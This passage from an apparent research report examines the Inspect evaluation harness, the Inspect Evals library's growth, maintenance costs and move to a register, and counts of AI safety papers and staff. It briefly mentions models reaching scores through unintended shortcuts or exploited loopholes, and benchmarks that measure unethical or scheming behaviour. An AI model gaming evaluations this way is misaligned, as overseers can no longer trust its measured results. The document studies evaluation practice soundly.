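Some newcomers worked on projects that existed because of the shared software. A former iPhone software engineer was trying out new careers when CaML, a group that makes benchmarks of compassion towards animals, asked for help putting its MORU Bench on Inspect. *Fit testing AI benchmarking* reports that the maintainers of Inspect Evals accepted the work within three weeks. The engineer found it more like the old job than anything else in the career change, even though the programming language was unfamiliar. It was also the engineer's first project with the coding agent Claude Code, so it is unclear how much of the speed came from the harness.

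In *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, another programmer describes converting a benchmark of 30 text adventure games that measures how often a model acts unethically while pursuing a goal. Most of the trouble came from the original code, which rarely stated what kind of data it expected. Claude wrote nearly all of a file that supplied the missing information. Inspect handled averages over repeated runs well, but it required every run to report the same set of scores, and the old code left some out when they were zero. When testing the most expensive model, the programmer ran out of credits after 24 of the 30 games.

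Conversions like this add an entry to Inspect Evals without adding a new test to the field, but they can still be worthwhile. The programmer argues that a new model may be less ethical than the last one, so somebody should rerun this kind of benchmark on every generation, and people are more likely to do that with a tool they already know.

### The people who don't write posts

People who fail to install a harness rarely publish an account of it, so positive posts from newcomers don't show how many people tried. BlueDot chose the debate project from the sprint's submissions, so it may have gone better than most of the others. The praise in Arcadia Impact's funding appeal, *Inspect Evals*, has a similar weakness, because the organisation asked users for statements in support.

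The newcomers' accounts give some outside support to the makers' claim that harnesses make the field easier to enter. But none of these newcomers says they would have stayed out of the field without Inspect. Three of the four came to Inspect through a bounty, a sprint or an incubator, and might have used whatever tool the organisers suggested.

The established teams are even weaker evidence about whether a shared harness brings newcomers into the field. Apollo and METR were already working in it, and a safety institute would test models whatever software it used.

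A training course could test whether Inspect helps newcomers by randomly assigning half its participants to use it, giving the other half only access to a model, and counting how many in each group had a working evaluation after a week. A sprint of 14 people would be too small. If six of seven finished with Inspect and three of seven without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in Inspect's favour about 13% of the time. The course would also have to allow coding agents for everyone or ban them, since they now do much of the same work as Inspect.

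## Records of a community library of evaluations, 2024 to 2026

Several of the newcomers' projects ended with a submission to Inspect Evals, the community library. Since 2024, the library's maintainers have published a fair amount about the work of checking, running and maintaining submitted code, including how many hours it took and who paid for it.

### What the library contains

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a handful of examples for Inspect's users. AISI officially launched it that November in partnership with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Announcing the launch, Allaire cited duplicated work and a lack of outside review as reasons for sharing benchmark code. The library then had "dozens" of evaluations and more than a dozen contributors.

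Abbas and colleagues counted more than 70 evaluations in the library in July 2025. Arcadia Impact, which was managing the library under contract to AISI, counted more than 90 that September. The maintainers reported more than 120 for May 2026 in Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. Going by these rounded totals, the library gained about 20 evaluations between July and September 2025 and about 30 over the next eight months.

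The figure of over 200 evaluations in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation includes collections other than Inspect Evals. The institute's June 2026 catalogue has 222 entries, with 129 from Inspect Evals and 93 from Inspect Harbor, a package that lets Inspect run tasks written for a different framework. Some benchmarks are in both collections, including GAIA, a test of general assistants, and the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. One set of reasoning games has four entries. The catalogue therefore overstates the number of distinct evaluations.

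Of the 129 entries from Inspect Evals, 39 (about 30%) are listed under cybersecurity, safeguards or scheming. These headings are only a rough guide to what counts as safety work. For example, a test of flattery is listed under "Assistants" and a test of social stereotypes under "Safeguards". But most of the library measures general ability.

The library also grew mainly through the conversion of existing evaluations to Inspect. All but 11 of the 129 entries link to a paper, a dataset or some other outside source. This was deliberate, since according to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, the maintainers prefer benchmarks that researchers already use and cite. They generally turn down evaluations that an individual has designed without publishing them elsewhere or finding other users. The library's growth therefore shows that many people were willing to convert evaluations to Inspect,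 but it is weak evidence that Inspect led anyone to create new ones.

### Five weeks to convert a benchmark

Arcadia Impact organised some of the contributors into cohorts. Abbas and colleagues wanted the cohorts to keep up with new benchmarks and to teach volunteers how to build evaluations. Each cohort had five to ten volunteer engineers, who worked for five weeks under one technical project manager.

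After an introductory week, each volunteer wrote a plan covering the evaluation's scope, method and scoring, and how to verify the results. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding began. This was meant to catch misunderstandings early, when they would take an hour to fix instead of a week. The manager and a peer then reviewed a draft of the code, and volunteers worked in pairs to test each other's evaluations on part of the data. Finally, each volunteer submitted the code with a report of the results.

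The maintainers also had to decide which benchmarks were worth converting. They looked for candidates in technical reports, a newsletter and suggestions from users, rated how hard each would be to convert, and gave some priority to those that filled gaps in the library's coverage. Judging a benchmark's quality could require expertise in its subject. Contributors who came on their own could choose from a public list of wanted evaluations, and the maintainers answered their questions and reviewed their code.

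AISI paid for the library's development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, paid for the coordination of the cohorts. This makes it hard to say how much of the growth was due to Inspect. The harness probably helped make a five-week conversion practical for a volunteer, but the volunteers also had a manager, weekly deadlines and someone to review their plans, all of which cost money.

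### Checking that the results match

A converted benchmark is useful only if it gives the same results as the original, so the maintainers required contributors to run leading models on it and show that the scores fell within 5% of the original ones. Larger gaps were fairly common, according to Abbas and colleagues, because the benchmark's creators often had not published the exact settings they used, such as temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers. Some of the original code also had bugs. When scores didn't match, someone therefore had to find out whether the volunteer had made a mistake, the creators had made one, or both versions were correct but used different settings.

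Contributors were supposed to run the whole dataset if they could. Many could not afford to, and tested a random sample instead, spending at most $100 or using 10% to 20% of the data.

Small samples make the 5% check much less reliable. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, a model's true score is 50%, and the contributor runs 50 of the questions. The standard error of the measured score is

**√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07**

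or about seven percentage points. If the check allows a gap of five points in either direction, a perfect conversion would fail nearly half the time. A faulty conversion that scores eight points too low would pass about 30% of the time. For a benchmark with 10,000 questions, a 10% sample has a standard error of only 1.6 points, so the check works much better. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that sampling adds noise and can miss rare but important cases.

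A model can also answer the same question differently each time. To decide how many repeats a benchmark needs, the maintainers took 100 random questions and ran each one ten times. They then looked for a number of repeats, K, large enough that

**average variance within a question / K**

was much smaller than the variance between the questions' average scores. Beyond that point, extra repeats add little. The method is sensible, but it takes 1,000 answers just to plan the test.

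Agentic evaluations were harder still. They tend to have few tasks, and an agent may fail all of them. A score of zero could mean that the tasks were very difficult or that a tool was broken, so contributors had to read the logs to rule out obvious faults. Maintainers also had to repeat manual tests whenever somebody changed an evaluation, so each evaluation they accepted committed them to future work.

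### Too few engineers

By September 2025, Arcadia Impact did not have enough people for this work. It aimed to respond to new code submissions within three days, to follow-ups within 24 hours and to bug reports within three days. Judging by its past data, meeting those targets more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering work, apparently per week, but Arcadia expected to have fewer than 45.

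Arcadia asked AISI to fund an increase from 1.5 full-time staff to 3. AISI funded 1.2, because of budget constraints and a new requirement to include value-added tax in the contract price. The contract was worth £53,000 for September to November, so Arcadia appealed for another $50,000, which would bring the budget to £90,000 and pay for about three full-time staff. That budget comes to about £1,000 per evaluation for three months. It would also cover reviews of new submissions and improvements to the library, so keeping only the existing evaluations running would cost less.

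The appeal also described what users disliked. Arcadia had interviewed more than a dozen researchers and engineers in June, and in September it received detailed feedback from six people at AISI and two at CAISI. One problem was that users could not always trust the results. Some evaluations visibly crashed, but others produced a score even though a tool was badly configured or the model had found an unintended shortcut that nobody had noticed. Users who worried about such silent failures ran their own checks, so several teams could end up checking the same code, which was the kind of duplication the library had been meant to end.

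Other failures came from packages that the evaluations rely on but other people maintain. An update to one of these packages can break an evaluation or silently change how it behaves. Version 4.0.0 of one Hugging Face package, for example, broke some evaluations. Users also wanted to change scorers and sandboxes without editing the library's code, and to run hundreds of copies of a test at once.

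Arcadia says many of these problems arose because researchers wrote the evaluations for papers, while AISI and CAISI wanted to use them in high-stakes testing before a model's release. Researchers get little credit for the additional testing and engineering that pre-release use requires, and a shared harness does not change that incentive.

In a statement supporting the appeal, Michael Schmatz of AISI wrote that CAISI had based its version of the Cybench hacking test on the one in the library, and that the collection gave newcomers examples to learn from. Sid Black, also at AISI, wrote that the library let a research team test models on a much wider range of evaluations. Three outside contributors praised the maintainers' help, and one said they usually got a review within a day. However, Arcadia's own feedback included complaints from users and contributors about slow responses.

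The appeal reached its target on Manifund, a funding platform where selected people, called regrantors, decide how to spend donors' money. At the time, the library needed small emergency grants to keep up with its code reviews, even though two governments' testers relied on it. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, gave $10,000 and argued that the library deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars from a large funder. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over in the long term.

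Some help came from contributors. Of Duong's 56 accepted changes, 25 were to Inspect Evals, where Duong worked through open issues when blocked on other work. Matt Fisher, the library's main senior engineer since January 2025, joined as a volunteer in July 2024. But even a volunteer's bug fix takes some of a maintainer's time, because somebody has to check that it works and hasn't changed the scores.

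### Coding agents take on some of the maintenance

By early 2026, the maintainers were using coding agents for parts of this work. Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md* contains instructions for reviewing an evaluation against a checklist, repairing failed software tests and searching the whole library for one kind of fault. When an agent repairs an evaluation, it has to rate how confident it is that it understands each checklist item. If its confidence is high, it makes the change. If medium, it does its best and writes down its questions, and if low, it leaves the item for a person.

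In another procedure, a model reads the histories of agents' attempts, with a recommended minimum of 100 samples. It looks for failures caused by network problems or missing software, correct answers marked wrong because of their format, and successes achieved by exploiting a loophole. The maintainers say this is faster than reading the histories by hand but warn that it may miss subtler problems.

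The instructions also limited the cost of the results report that had to accompany each new evaluation. Contributors were to run the full dataset or spend $5 per model, whichever was cheaper. Five dollars is plenty for many lists of short questions, but it would pay for only two attempts at the $2 per run in the earlier web application example. Agents could do more of the checking, but the model runs still cost money. The maintainers considered 20 samples the minimum for a meaningful test, and contributors who could not afford that many could ask them for help.

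### The library stops accepting new code

On May 8, 2026, the maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Contributors now keep that code in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists it in a register. The maintainers said they made the change because maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package was "not sustainable" as the number of evaluations grew.

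One tradeoff in maintaining the library is between stable results and ease of use. Fixing the exact version of every outside package an evaluation uses helps it give the same results next year as it does today. But the library's evaluations are all part of one package, so two that need different versions of the same software cannot run in the same installation. Giving each evaluation its own container would solve this, but the maintainers found that less convenient for users and developers.

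The other conflict is between quality and openness. Users want evaluations they can rely on, and the maintainers saw no easy way to guarantee that without thorough checks. Making every contributor pass those checks caused what they considered unreasonable friction, and it would not scale. Ten months earlier, Abbas and colleagues had been more hopeful, concluding that cohorts let the library take in more contributions while maintaining quality.

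The maintainers cite as a precedent Helm, a tool for installing software on computer clusters (unrelated to Stanford's HELM). Helm's users had also built a shared collection that grew too large to sustain, and its developers replaced it with an index of outside repositories.

A contributor adds an evaluation to the register by submitting a short file that points to one exact version of the code. The Inspect Evals guide requires that the evaluation be installable, run on Inspect and define its tasks in the standard way. The maintainers have made their guidelines on validity and scoring optional. They planned to show how well each evaluation follows the guidelines, so that users could decide how much that matters.

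Each submission can add at most ten evaluations. Simple automated checks confirm that the file is in the right format, that the code is public and that the evaluation's name is not already taken. For new entries and significant changes, Claude Code then checks that the evaluation's tasks exist, that they have a dataset and a scorer, and that the description matches the code. It also looks for security problems, such as code that steals passwords or runs a model's output outside a sandbox. A failed check blocks the submission, though a maintainer can overrule Claude Code and contributors can appeal.

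None of these checks compares an evaluation's scores with the original results. An evaluation with a faulty scorer could pass them all if its code has the right parts and an accurate description.

The changes moved several kinds of work to other people:

| Work | Before May 2026 | For evaluations in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | Contributor | Contributor |
| Reviewing the code | Maintainers | Claude Code, for basic faults and security |
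| Matching the original scores | Contributor, with maintainers' review | Not required for listing |
| Repairing it after outside updates | Mainly the maintainers | Owner of the outside repository |
| Deciding whether to trust it | Maintainers and users | Mainly users |

This may create more work for users. They now install each outside evaluation from its own repository, which avoids software conflicts but means running code that the library's maintainers may never have read. According to *create-eval*, a page in SkillsMP's directory of skills for AI agents, the library's repository includes instructions that a coding agent can follow to audit such an evaluation for malicious code, weak sandboxes and exposed passwords. A separate set of instructions covers whether an evaluation measures what it is supposed to. If ten teams use the same evaluation, all ten may run these checks. Users complained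 about this kind of duplicated effort in 2025, though coding agents should reduce the work each check takes. A reliable public quality rating would remove much of the duplication.

Immediately after the May change, the maintainers still welcomed bug fixes from anyone. In their contribution guide, they encouraged people to use coding agents, as long as a person reviewed and tested the code before submitting it. They did not want to talk with an unlabelled AI, so they also asked contributors to write their own replies to human reviewers.

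By autumn the rules were stricter. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), released on September 25, announced that the maintainers would accept code changes only from people they had approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload logs that demonstrate it. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on November 23, includes the same rule. Both releases name Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks, as the library's maintainer. Neither gives a reason for requiring approval. The reasons the maintainers gave in May were about new evaluations, and do not explain why an unapproved contributor can no longer submit a one-line correction.

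### Cheaper to write, no cheaper to look after

Judging by the records, checking and maintaining evaluations became the main limit on the library's growth. This can easily happen. Suppose volunteers add 40 evaluations a year to a library of 100. Each new evaluation takes 40 hours to write and eight to review, and each one already in the library needs ten hours of maintenance a year. The volunteers then spend 1,600 hours a year writing, and the maintainers spend 1,320 on review and maintenance.

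If better tools cut the writing time to ten hours and volunteers respond by submitting 120 evaluations a year, the volunteers' total time falls to 1,200 hours. The maintainers' time rises to 1,960 hours in the first year and 3,160 in the second, when there are 220 evaluations to look after. These figures are invented, and coding agents may cut reviewing time too. But the time spent on maintenance depends on every evaluation the library has ever accepted, so it keeps growing even if the number of submissions stays the same.

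The rule that a researcher starts a project when its value exceeds the effort required doesn't account for maintenance, because most of that work falls on somebody else. A volunteer may reasonably spend a weekend on an evaluation for the experience, without counting the maintainer's hours. The evaluation can then take more work to maintain than it is worth to the library. The register makes contributors responsible for more of the maintenance, which may discourage some of them from submitting evaluations they don't intend to look after. It also makes abandoned evaluations more likely, since nobody at Inspect Evals has to repair code in an outside repository.

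The maintainers objected to having to maintain everything in one package, not to the number of evaluations. They wrote that the register would make it easier to share evaluations, and user feedback from 2025 included requests for more agentic tests that don't need a sandbox.

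## Counts of papers, researchers and organisations

Inspect Evals consists mostly of converted benchmarks, so counts of published papers are a better guide to how many new evaluations researchers create. Headcounts and founding dates can also help show whether evaluation work grew faster than other safety work, and whether it did so before or after the free software came out.

### Safety papers at the large conferences

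The leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used their titles and abstracts to sort them into four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and everything else. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class and assigned each of these one of 17 subjects. The table also shows how many safety papers appeared on arXiv, where researchers post work without waiting for a conference to accept it.

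| Year | Safety papers at the three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Safety preprints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | – |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 351 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 427 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 890 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 3,813 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | – |

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found much the same rise at ten conferences, including these three. Silva sorted 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 by topic to study how rarely safety research deals with racism. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when they made up 6.4% of the total. A model from a different developer matched 98% of the first-stage decisions about which papers to keep as safety or ethics.

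The two counts are not fully independent, because both used DeepSeek models and similar lists of subjects. The totals also depend heavily on the definition of safety. Silva compared the results with an earlier classification that treats general robustness as part of safety, and agreed with only 27% of its safety labels. Silva classified most of the rest as reliability or ordinary machine learning. The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the totals, because Silva's loose first count and stricter second count grew together.

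### How much of the safety work is evaluation

Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 55 (2.4%) are mainly about dangerous-capability evaluations and 657 are mainly about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Silva's larger set has 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations and 761 on interpretability.

Dangerous-capability evaluation is a narrow label that covers only part of the evaluation work. Silva has separate subjects for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness (91 papers), scheming and deception (14), and auditing and third-party evaluation (13). Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to bring out bad behaviour, has another 422. Some red-teaming papers run a fixed set of attacks on several models and score the results, which is plainly evaluation. Others present a new attack, which is closer to security research. A count of evaluation papers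 is therefore too low if it leaves out red-teaming and too high if it includes all of it.

A third count comes from *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of research on the safety of very capable AI. It covers the year to November 30, 2025, and includes blog posts and forum posts as well as papers. Its evaluation chapter lists 183 items, 57 of them on red-teaming. The chapter *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 202, *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* lists 222, and *Theory* lists 65. The shares below are out of the 672 items in these four chapters.

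| Count | Evaluation without red-teaming | Evaluation with red-teaming | Interpretability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 89 (4%) | 375 (16%) | 657 (28%) |
| Ten conferences, 2020–2025 (Silva) | 129 (6%) | 551 (25%) | 761 (35%) |
| *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* | 126 (19%) | 183 (27%) | 202 (30%) |

Interpretability is larger in every row, though only slightly in the last one. The bigger difference is in the first column, where evaluation without red-teaming makes up three to five times as large a share of the review as of the conference papers. The review draws on the work of about 120 known safety researchers and on the forums where they post, so it is closer to what people inside the safety community read. Somebody who follows those forums could reasonably think evaluations are much more common than a reader of conference proceedings would.

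The review's figures are rough. According to its *Methodology*, the same work can appear under several headings. Its evaluation chapter includes demonstrations that models can deceive, not all of which are strictly evaluations. But it leaves out general capability evaluations and most work on misuse, which would have raised the total. In a comment under the forum version of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a researcher also pointed out that three papers credited to their group had invented titles, although the links led to real work.

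The conference figures almost certainly understate the amount of evaluation work. Silva excluded NeurIPS's separate datasets and benchmarks track, the natural place to submit a new evaluation. The three-conference count must have excluded it too, because its total number of accepted papers matches Silva's for 2022 and 2023 and differs by one for 2024. Both counts also miss workshop papers and company and government reports. METR's time-horizon estimates and the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro would not appear in either.

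Papers on other subjects also contain some evaluation work. In Silva's sample, 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. A researcher who invents a new way to train models to be honest will usually run a benchmark before and after using it, but the paper still counts as alignment training. A harness saves time on this work too, which helps the research that evaluations supposedly crowd out.

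### Whether evaluation grew faster than the rest

Neither classification has a published table of evaluation papers by year, but Silva gives the shares of broader groups, which can be converted into approximate paper counts.

| Group of subjects | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 (56%) | 417 (33%) |
| Robustness, red-teaming, alignment training, safeguards and evaluation | 6 (18%) | 770 (60%) |
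| Agent foundations (the mathematical theory of ideal agents) | 6 (18%) | 8 (1%) |

The second group grew much faster than interpretability, but evaluation and red-teaming together make up only a little under half of its papers over the whole period, and evaluation alone makes up about a tenth. The rest is mainly alignment training, adversarial robustness and safeguards. The growth rates are also unreliable, because the group started with six papers. At the three conferences, dangerous-capability evaluation, scheming and monitoring started from almost no papers, so any growth rate for them would be enormous but mean very little. Interpretability must have added far more papers than dangerous-capability evaluation did.

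A log of 323 dated events in the history of AI safety, such as major papers, new institutes and new laws, shows a similar pattern. Excluding grants, the log lists four evaluation events in 2022 and 2023 and 12 from 2024 to mid-2026. Interpretability events rose from three to 12 over the same periods. Part of both increases comes from the log's compiler searching the recent years much more thoroughly than the early ones.

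The evidence for especially fast growth is stronger inside the safety community. The review's 2025 edition gave evaluation a top-level section because there was so much of it. The whole review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but this is not a clean measure of growth because the increase came partly from its compilers looking harder. They estimate that the field actually grew by around 20% a year.

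### Whether the growth came before Inspect

AISI released Inspect on May 10, 2024, and the number of safety papers at the three conferences more than tripled that year. But conference papers are finished months before the conference takes place. The deadlines for full papers were September 28, 2023, for ICLR 2024; February 1, 2024, for ICML; and May 22 for NeurIPS, twelve days after Inspect came out. A team that had nearly finished a NeurIPS paper might have used Inspect for a last experiment, but hardly anyone could have started and finished a project in those twelve days.

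Silva's ten conferences include EMNLP, a language processing conference whose mid-June 2024 deadline was about five weeks after Inspect's release. EMNLP accepted 1,264 papers that year. Safety papers at all ten conferences increased by 420, so a third of EMNLP's papers would have had to be additional safety papers for EMNLP alone to account for the increase. Inspect therefore cannot have caused the jump from 2023 to 2024.

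The number of preprints had already doubled from 2022 to 2023, before Inspect existed. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research-data group at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition of safety and also found an especially big jump in 2023. Many more researchers began to study language models that year, after ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

The LM Evaluation Harness is harder to rule out as a cause of the growth, because it had been available since September 2021 and anyone writing a paper in 2023 could have used it. But if the software alone had been enough to set off the growth, the increase would probably have come sooner. The three conferences accepted only 31 safety papers in 2021 and 48 in 2022. The harness may have helped researchers respond to the interest that came with ChatGPT, since they could start using it immediately.

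Inspect could have contributed more to papers at the 2025 and 2026 conferences, but the evidence is mixed. Safety's share of accepted papers grew by a factor of 2.7 in 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 1.4 in 2026. Relative growth therefore slowed once Inspect was available, but absolute growth did not, as the conferences added 269 safety papers in 2024 and 374 in 2025. A new tool could have kept the numbers rising as initial interest faded, but so could many other things.

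Most of this later growth was outside evaluation. Even if all 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluation appeared in 2025 and 2026 and could not have been written without Inspect, they would be only about 3% of the 1,743 safety papers from those two years. Counting papers on behavioural evaluations and red-teaming would raise Inspect's possible contribution considerably, though many of those studies could be done with little more than a script that sends prompts to a model.

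Interpretability offers a rough comparison, because a project that examines a model's internal workings has much less use for an evaluation harness. Preprints on interpretability rose from 125 in 2023 to 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025, a fivefold increase in two years, while safety preprints as a whole grew about fourfold. A safety subject could evidently grow very quickly in this period without Inspect. But interpretability has free software of its own, such as TransformerLens, a library for inspecting the internal activity of language models, so both subjects may have grown because they had good tools. The preprint figures come from searches for particular phrases, so they rise when a phrase becomes fashionable, even if researchers are doing the same work as before.

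A better test would be to search the full text of each evaluation paper for the harness it used, then compare agentic evaluations, where Inspect saves the most work, with question-and-answer tests, where it saves little. If Inspect mattered, the number of agentic evaluations should have grown faster than the number of question-and-answer tests from about the autumn of 2024, and a growing share of the agentic papers should mention Inspect. Even that would not show that researchers needed Inspect, because a popular tool will appear in many papers that would have been written anyway. Download counts are even weaker evidence, because an automated software test that installs Inspect afresh each time can add thousands of downloads without any new users.

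### Organisations and their staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the number of people working full time on AI safety, organisation by organisation. It finds about 600 in technical research in 2025, up from an estimated 300 in 2022, and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. It lists three organisations under evaluation: AISI with 50 technical staff, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. These 100 people are about a sixth of the technical total. The ten organisations it lists under interpretability have 122 people.

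All three evaluation organisations are older than Inspect. AISI and Apollo started in 2023, and METR began in 2022 as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on safety theory.

The list also includes 20 technical organisations founded in 2024 or 2025. Six work on interpretability, and none is classed under evaluation. If Inspect had made it much easier to set up a specialist evaluation group, one might expect at least a few by then. However, some evaluation work is listed under other categories. The benchmark group CaML, which started in 2024, is under language model safety. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are under interpretability, although the company built Petri and Bloom.

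The headcount cannot show how quickly evaluation teams grew after they started. The author estimated each organisation's current size from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then applied that number to every year since its founding. The count therefore lists 50 technical staff at AISI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The curve shows when organisations started, weighted by their present size, and would look the same whether AISI hired everyone in its first month or hired most of its staff after Inspect came out.

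The total is probably too low as well. Readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noticed that its estimates for past years were higher than those in the 2022 edition, partly because the new edition included organisations the old one had missed. One reader calculated that if this continued, the current figure might be short by 50% to 100%. Evaluation staff at AI companies are especially easy to miss because many also do other work.

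### Newcomers, or people who left other safety work

Whether evaluation work displaces other safety research depends partly on where the researchers doing it come from. Most of the growth in safety papers at the three conferences came from outside the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder, through an author's affiliation or the acknowledgements. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with searchable text had such a link. Linked papers therefore make up 145 of the 945 additional papers, or about 15%. The search probably missed around a tenth of these links, which would hardly change the result.

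Technical staff grew 21% a year on the headcount's fitted trend, or a little under 50% over two years, while safety papers at the three conferences increased more than sevenfold between 2023 and 2025. Unless the existing groups became about five times as productive, most of the extra papers must have come from people outside them.

Many of these people are probably academics who used to work on other parts of machine learning. In *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, Corm describes building a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Corm started with about 350 known papers and collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude then read the ones it was confident were about safety. Corm thinks the vast majority of authors are pursuing academic careers and that few of the papers do much to reduce the danger from AI. This is an impression, since Corm, a former financial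 trader who is new to the field, did not count the authors' backgrounds. If it is right, most of those authors would otherwise have written about other parts of machine learning, and their safety papers took little away from the rest of safety research.

That conclusion applies to safety papers in general and may not hold for evaluation. Nobody has published the share of evaluation papers that come from outside the dedicated organisations, and some of the largest evaluation teams are inside them. Groups counted as outside may also not be new to safety. A university group could have worked on interpretability for years with ordinary research funding, then switched to red-teaming, and it would count as outside both before and after the switch.

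Agent foundations is the clearest candidate for a subject that lost many researchers to evaluation. Its share of safety papers fell from 18% to less than 1% in Silva's count, but this was because other subjects grew. The number of agent foundations papers rose slightly, from about six to eight. The field as a whole grew almost fortyfold, so agent foundations may well have lost people it would otherwise have attracted. Evaluation would be only one of the subjects that drew them, since interpretability and alignment training also grew so much.

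The dedicated organisations have less room to expand, so competition for staff is more plausible there. According to the headcount, METR now has 31 people, while the Alignment Research Center, where it began, has four. Some of METR's staff might have worked on theory without the evaluation team, but many were probably engineers with no interest in theory. If all 100 people at the three evaluation organisations had otherwise done other technical safety work, the rest of the field would be at most about a fifth larger. If half of them had, it would be about a tenth larger. Counting the evaluation teams at companies would raise these estimates, but counting the missing staff in every other category would lower them.

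Publication records could narrow this down further. A researcher could look up what everyone who wrote an evaluation paper in 2025 had published in 2022 and 2023. If many had worked on interpretability or theory, evaluation probably drew people from other safety research, whereas it probably brought new people in if most had worked on unrelated machine learning. Students with no earlier papers would be hard to classify, because their records don't show whether they would otherwise have chosen interpretability or stayed out of safety.

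## Other causes of the growth: funding, government demand and recruitment

When AISI released Inspect in May 2024, people already had new reasons to build evaluations. A large grantmaker was paying for them, the UK government was hiring testers, and leading AI companies had promised to test their models for dangerous abilities. Under the earlier rule, a researcher starts a project if V > F + R. A harness lowers F, the effort of building an evaluation, and grants, jobs and testing commitments raise V, its value to whoever builds it.

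### Grants for agent benchmarks

On November 10, 2023, six months before Inspect came out, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents. Cotra (2023), in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, explained that experts disagreed about whether AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks within decades, and that the grants were meant to produce better evidence. The same day, Open Philanthropy also invited proposals for randomised trials, opinion polls, expert forecasts and other studies of how language models affect the real world.

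Open Philanthropy expected to pay between $300,000 and $3 million per benchmark, over six months to two years. It closed its call for benchmark proposals on July 26, 2024, after making $25 million in grants. The companion call had closed that May after $2 million in grants, according to Coefficient Giving.

The $25 million funded tests of what AI agents can do. Applicants had to create tasks in which an agent acts on an outside environment, such as a virtual machine or the internet, and report how at least one agent performed. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks from real jobs, with the hardest taking a human expert a few hours or more. It excluded question-and-answer benchmarks, tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and tests of models' values. This funding therefore explains little of the growth in behavioural evaluations or red-teaming.

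Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do, according to Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks*. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a benchmark of software engineering agents. The forum post *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objects that at least two of the grants went to professors who are developing agents. If those professors would otherwise have worked on agents, the grants took little away from other safety research.

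These sums are large compared with what a harness saves. In the 30-task example, Inspect saved $11,300, and the smallest grant Open Philanthropy expected to make was more than 26 times that. The funded benchmarks were probably much bigger than the example, so a harness may have saved their creators more, but someone with half a million dollars for a benchmark can afford to write their own harness.

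But the grants came too late to explain the jump in safety papers at the 2024 conferences. ICLR's deadline was six weeks before the call opened, and ICML's was less than 12 weeks after it opened. Even if every grant had been for $300,000, the $25 million would have funded only 83, while the three large conferences accepted 269 more safety papers in 2024 than in 2023.

Open Philanthropy launched another call in early 2025, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million and a deadline of April 1. This one also covered research on evaluation methods and on giving outside testers access to models. Open Philanthropy wanted this work, according to its *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, because many governance proposals depend on knowing what AI systems can do. For example, if a company promises to pause training when its model shows a certain ability, someone has to measure that ability.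 Inspect had been out for about nine months by then and could have made some of the proposed projects easier to carry out, but the offer of up to $5 million was probably the stronger attraction.

### Governments and companies that need tests

In June 2023, the UK government department that now contains AISI had one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). In November 2023, 11 countries and the leading AI companies agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park to work together on safety evaluations. AISI had tested an unreleased model by spring 2024, and that April it tested several public models for abilities in areas such as hacking and chemistry.

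UK AISI now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Most of these staff must have joined after Inspect's release, but the public release is very unlikely to have caused the hiring, because AISI had written Inspect and could have used it whether or not anyone else did.

Although AISI is associated with evaluations, its staff also study ways to make AI safer, and it is using more than £15 million in grants to support such research outside the institute. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects on problems such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems. AISI may therefore be helping the research that evaluations are supposed to crowd out.

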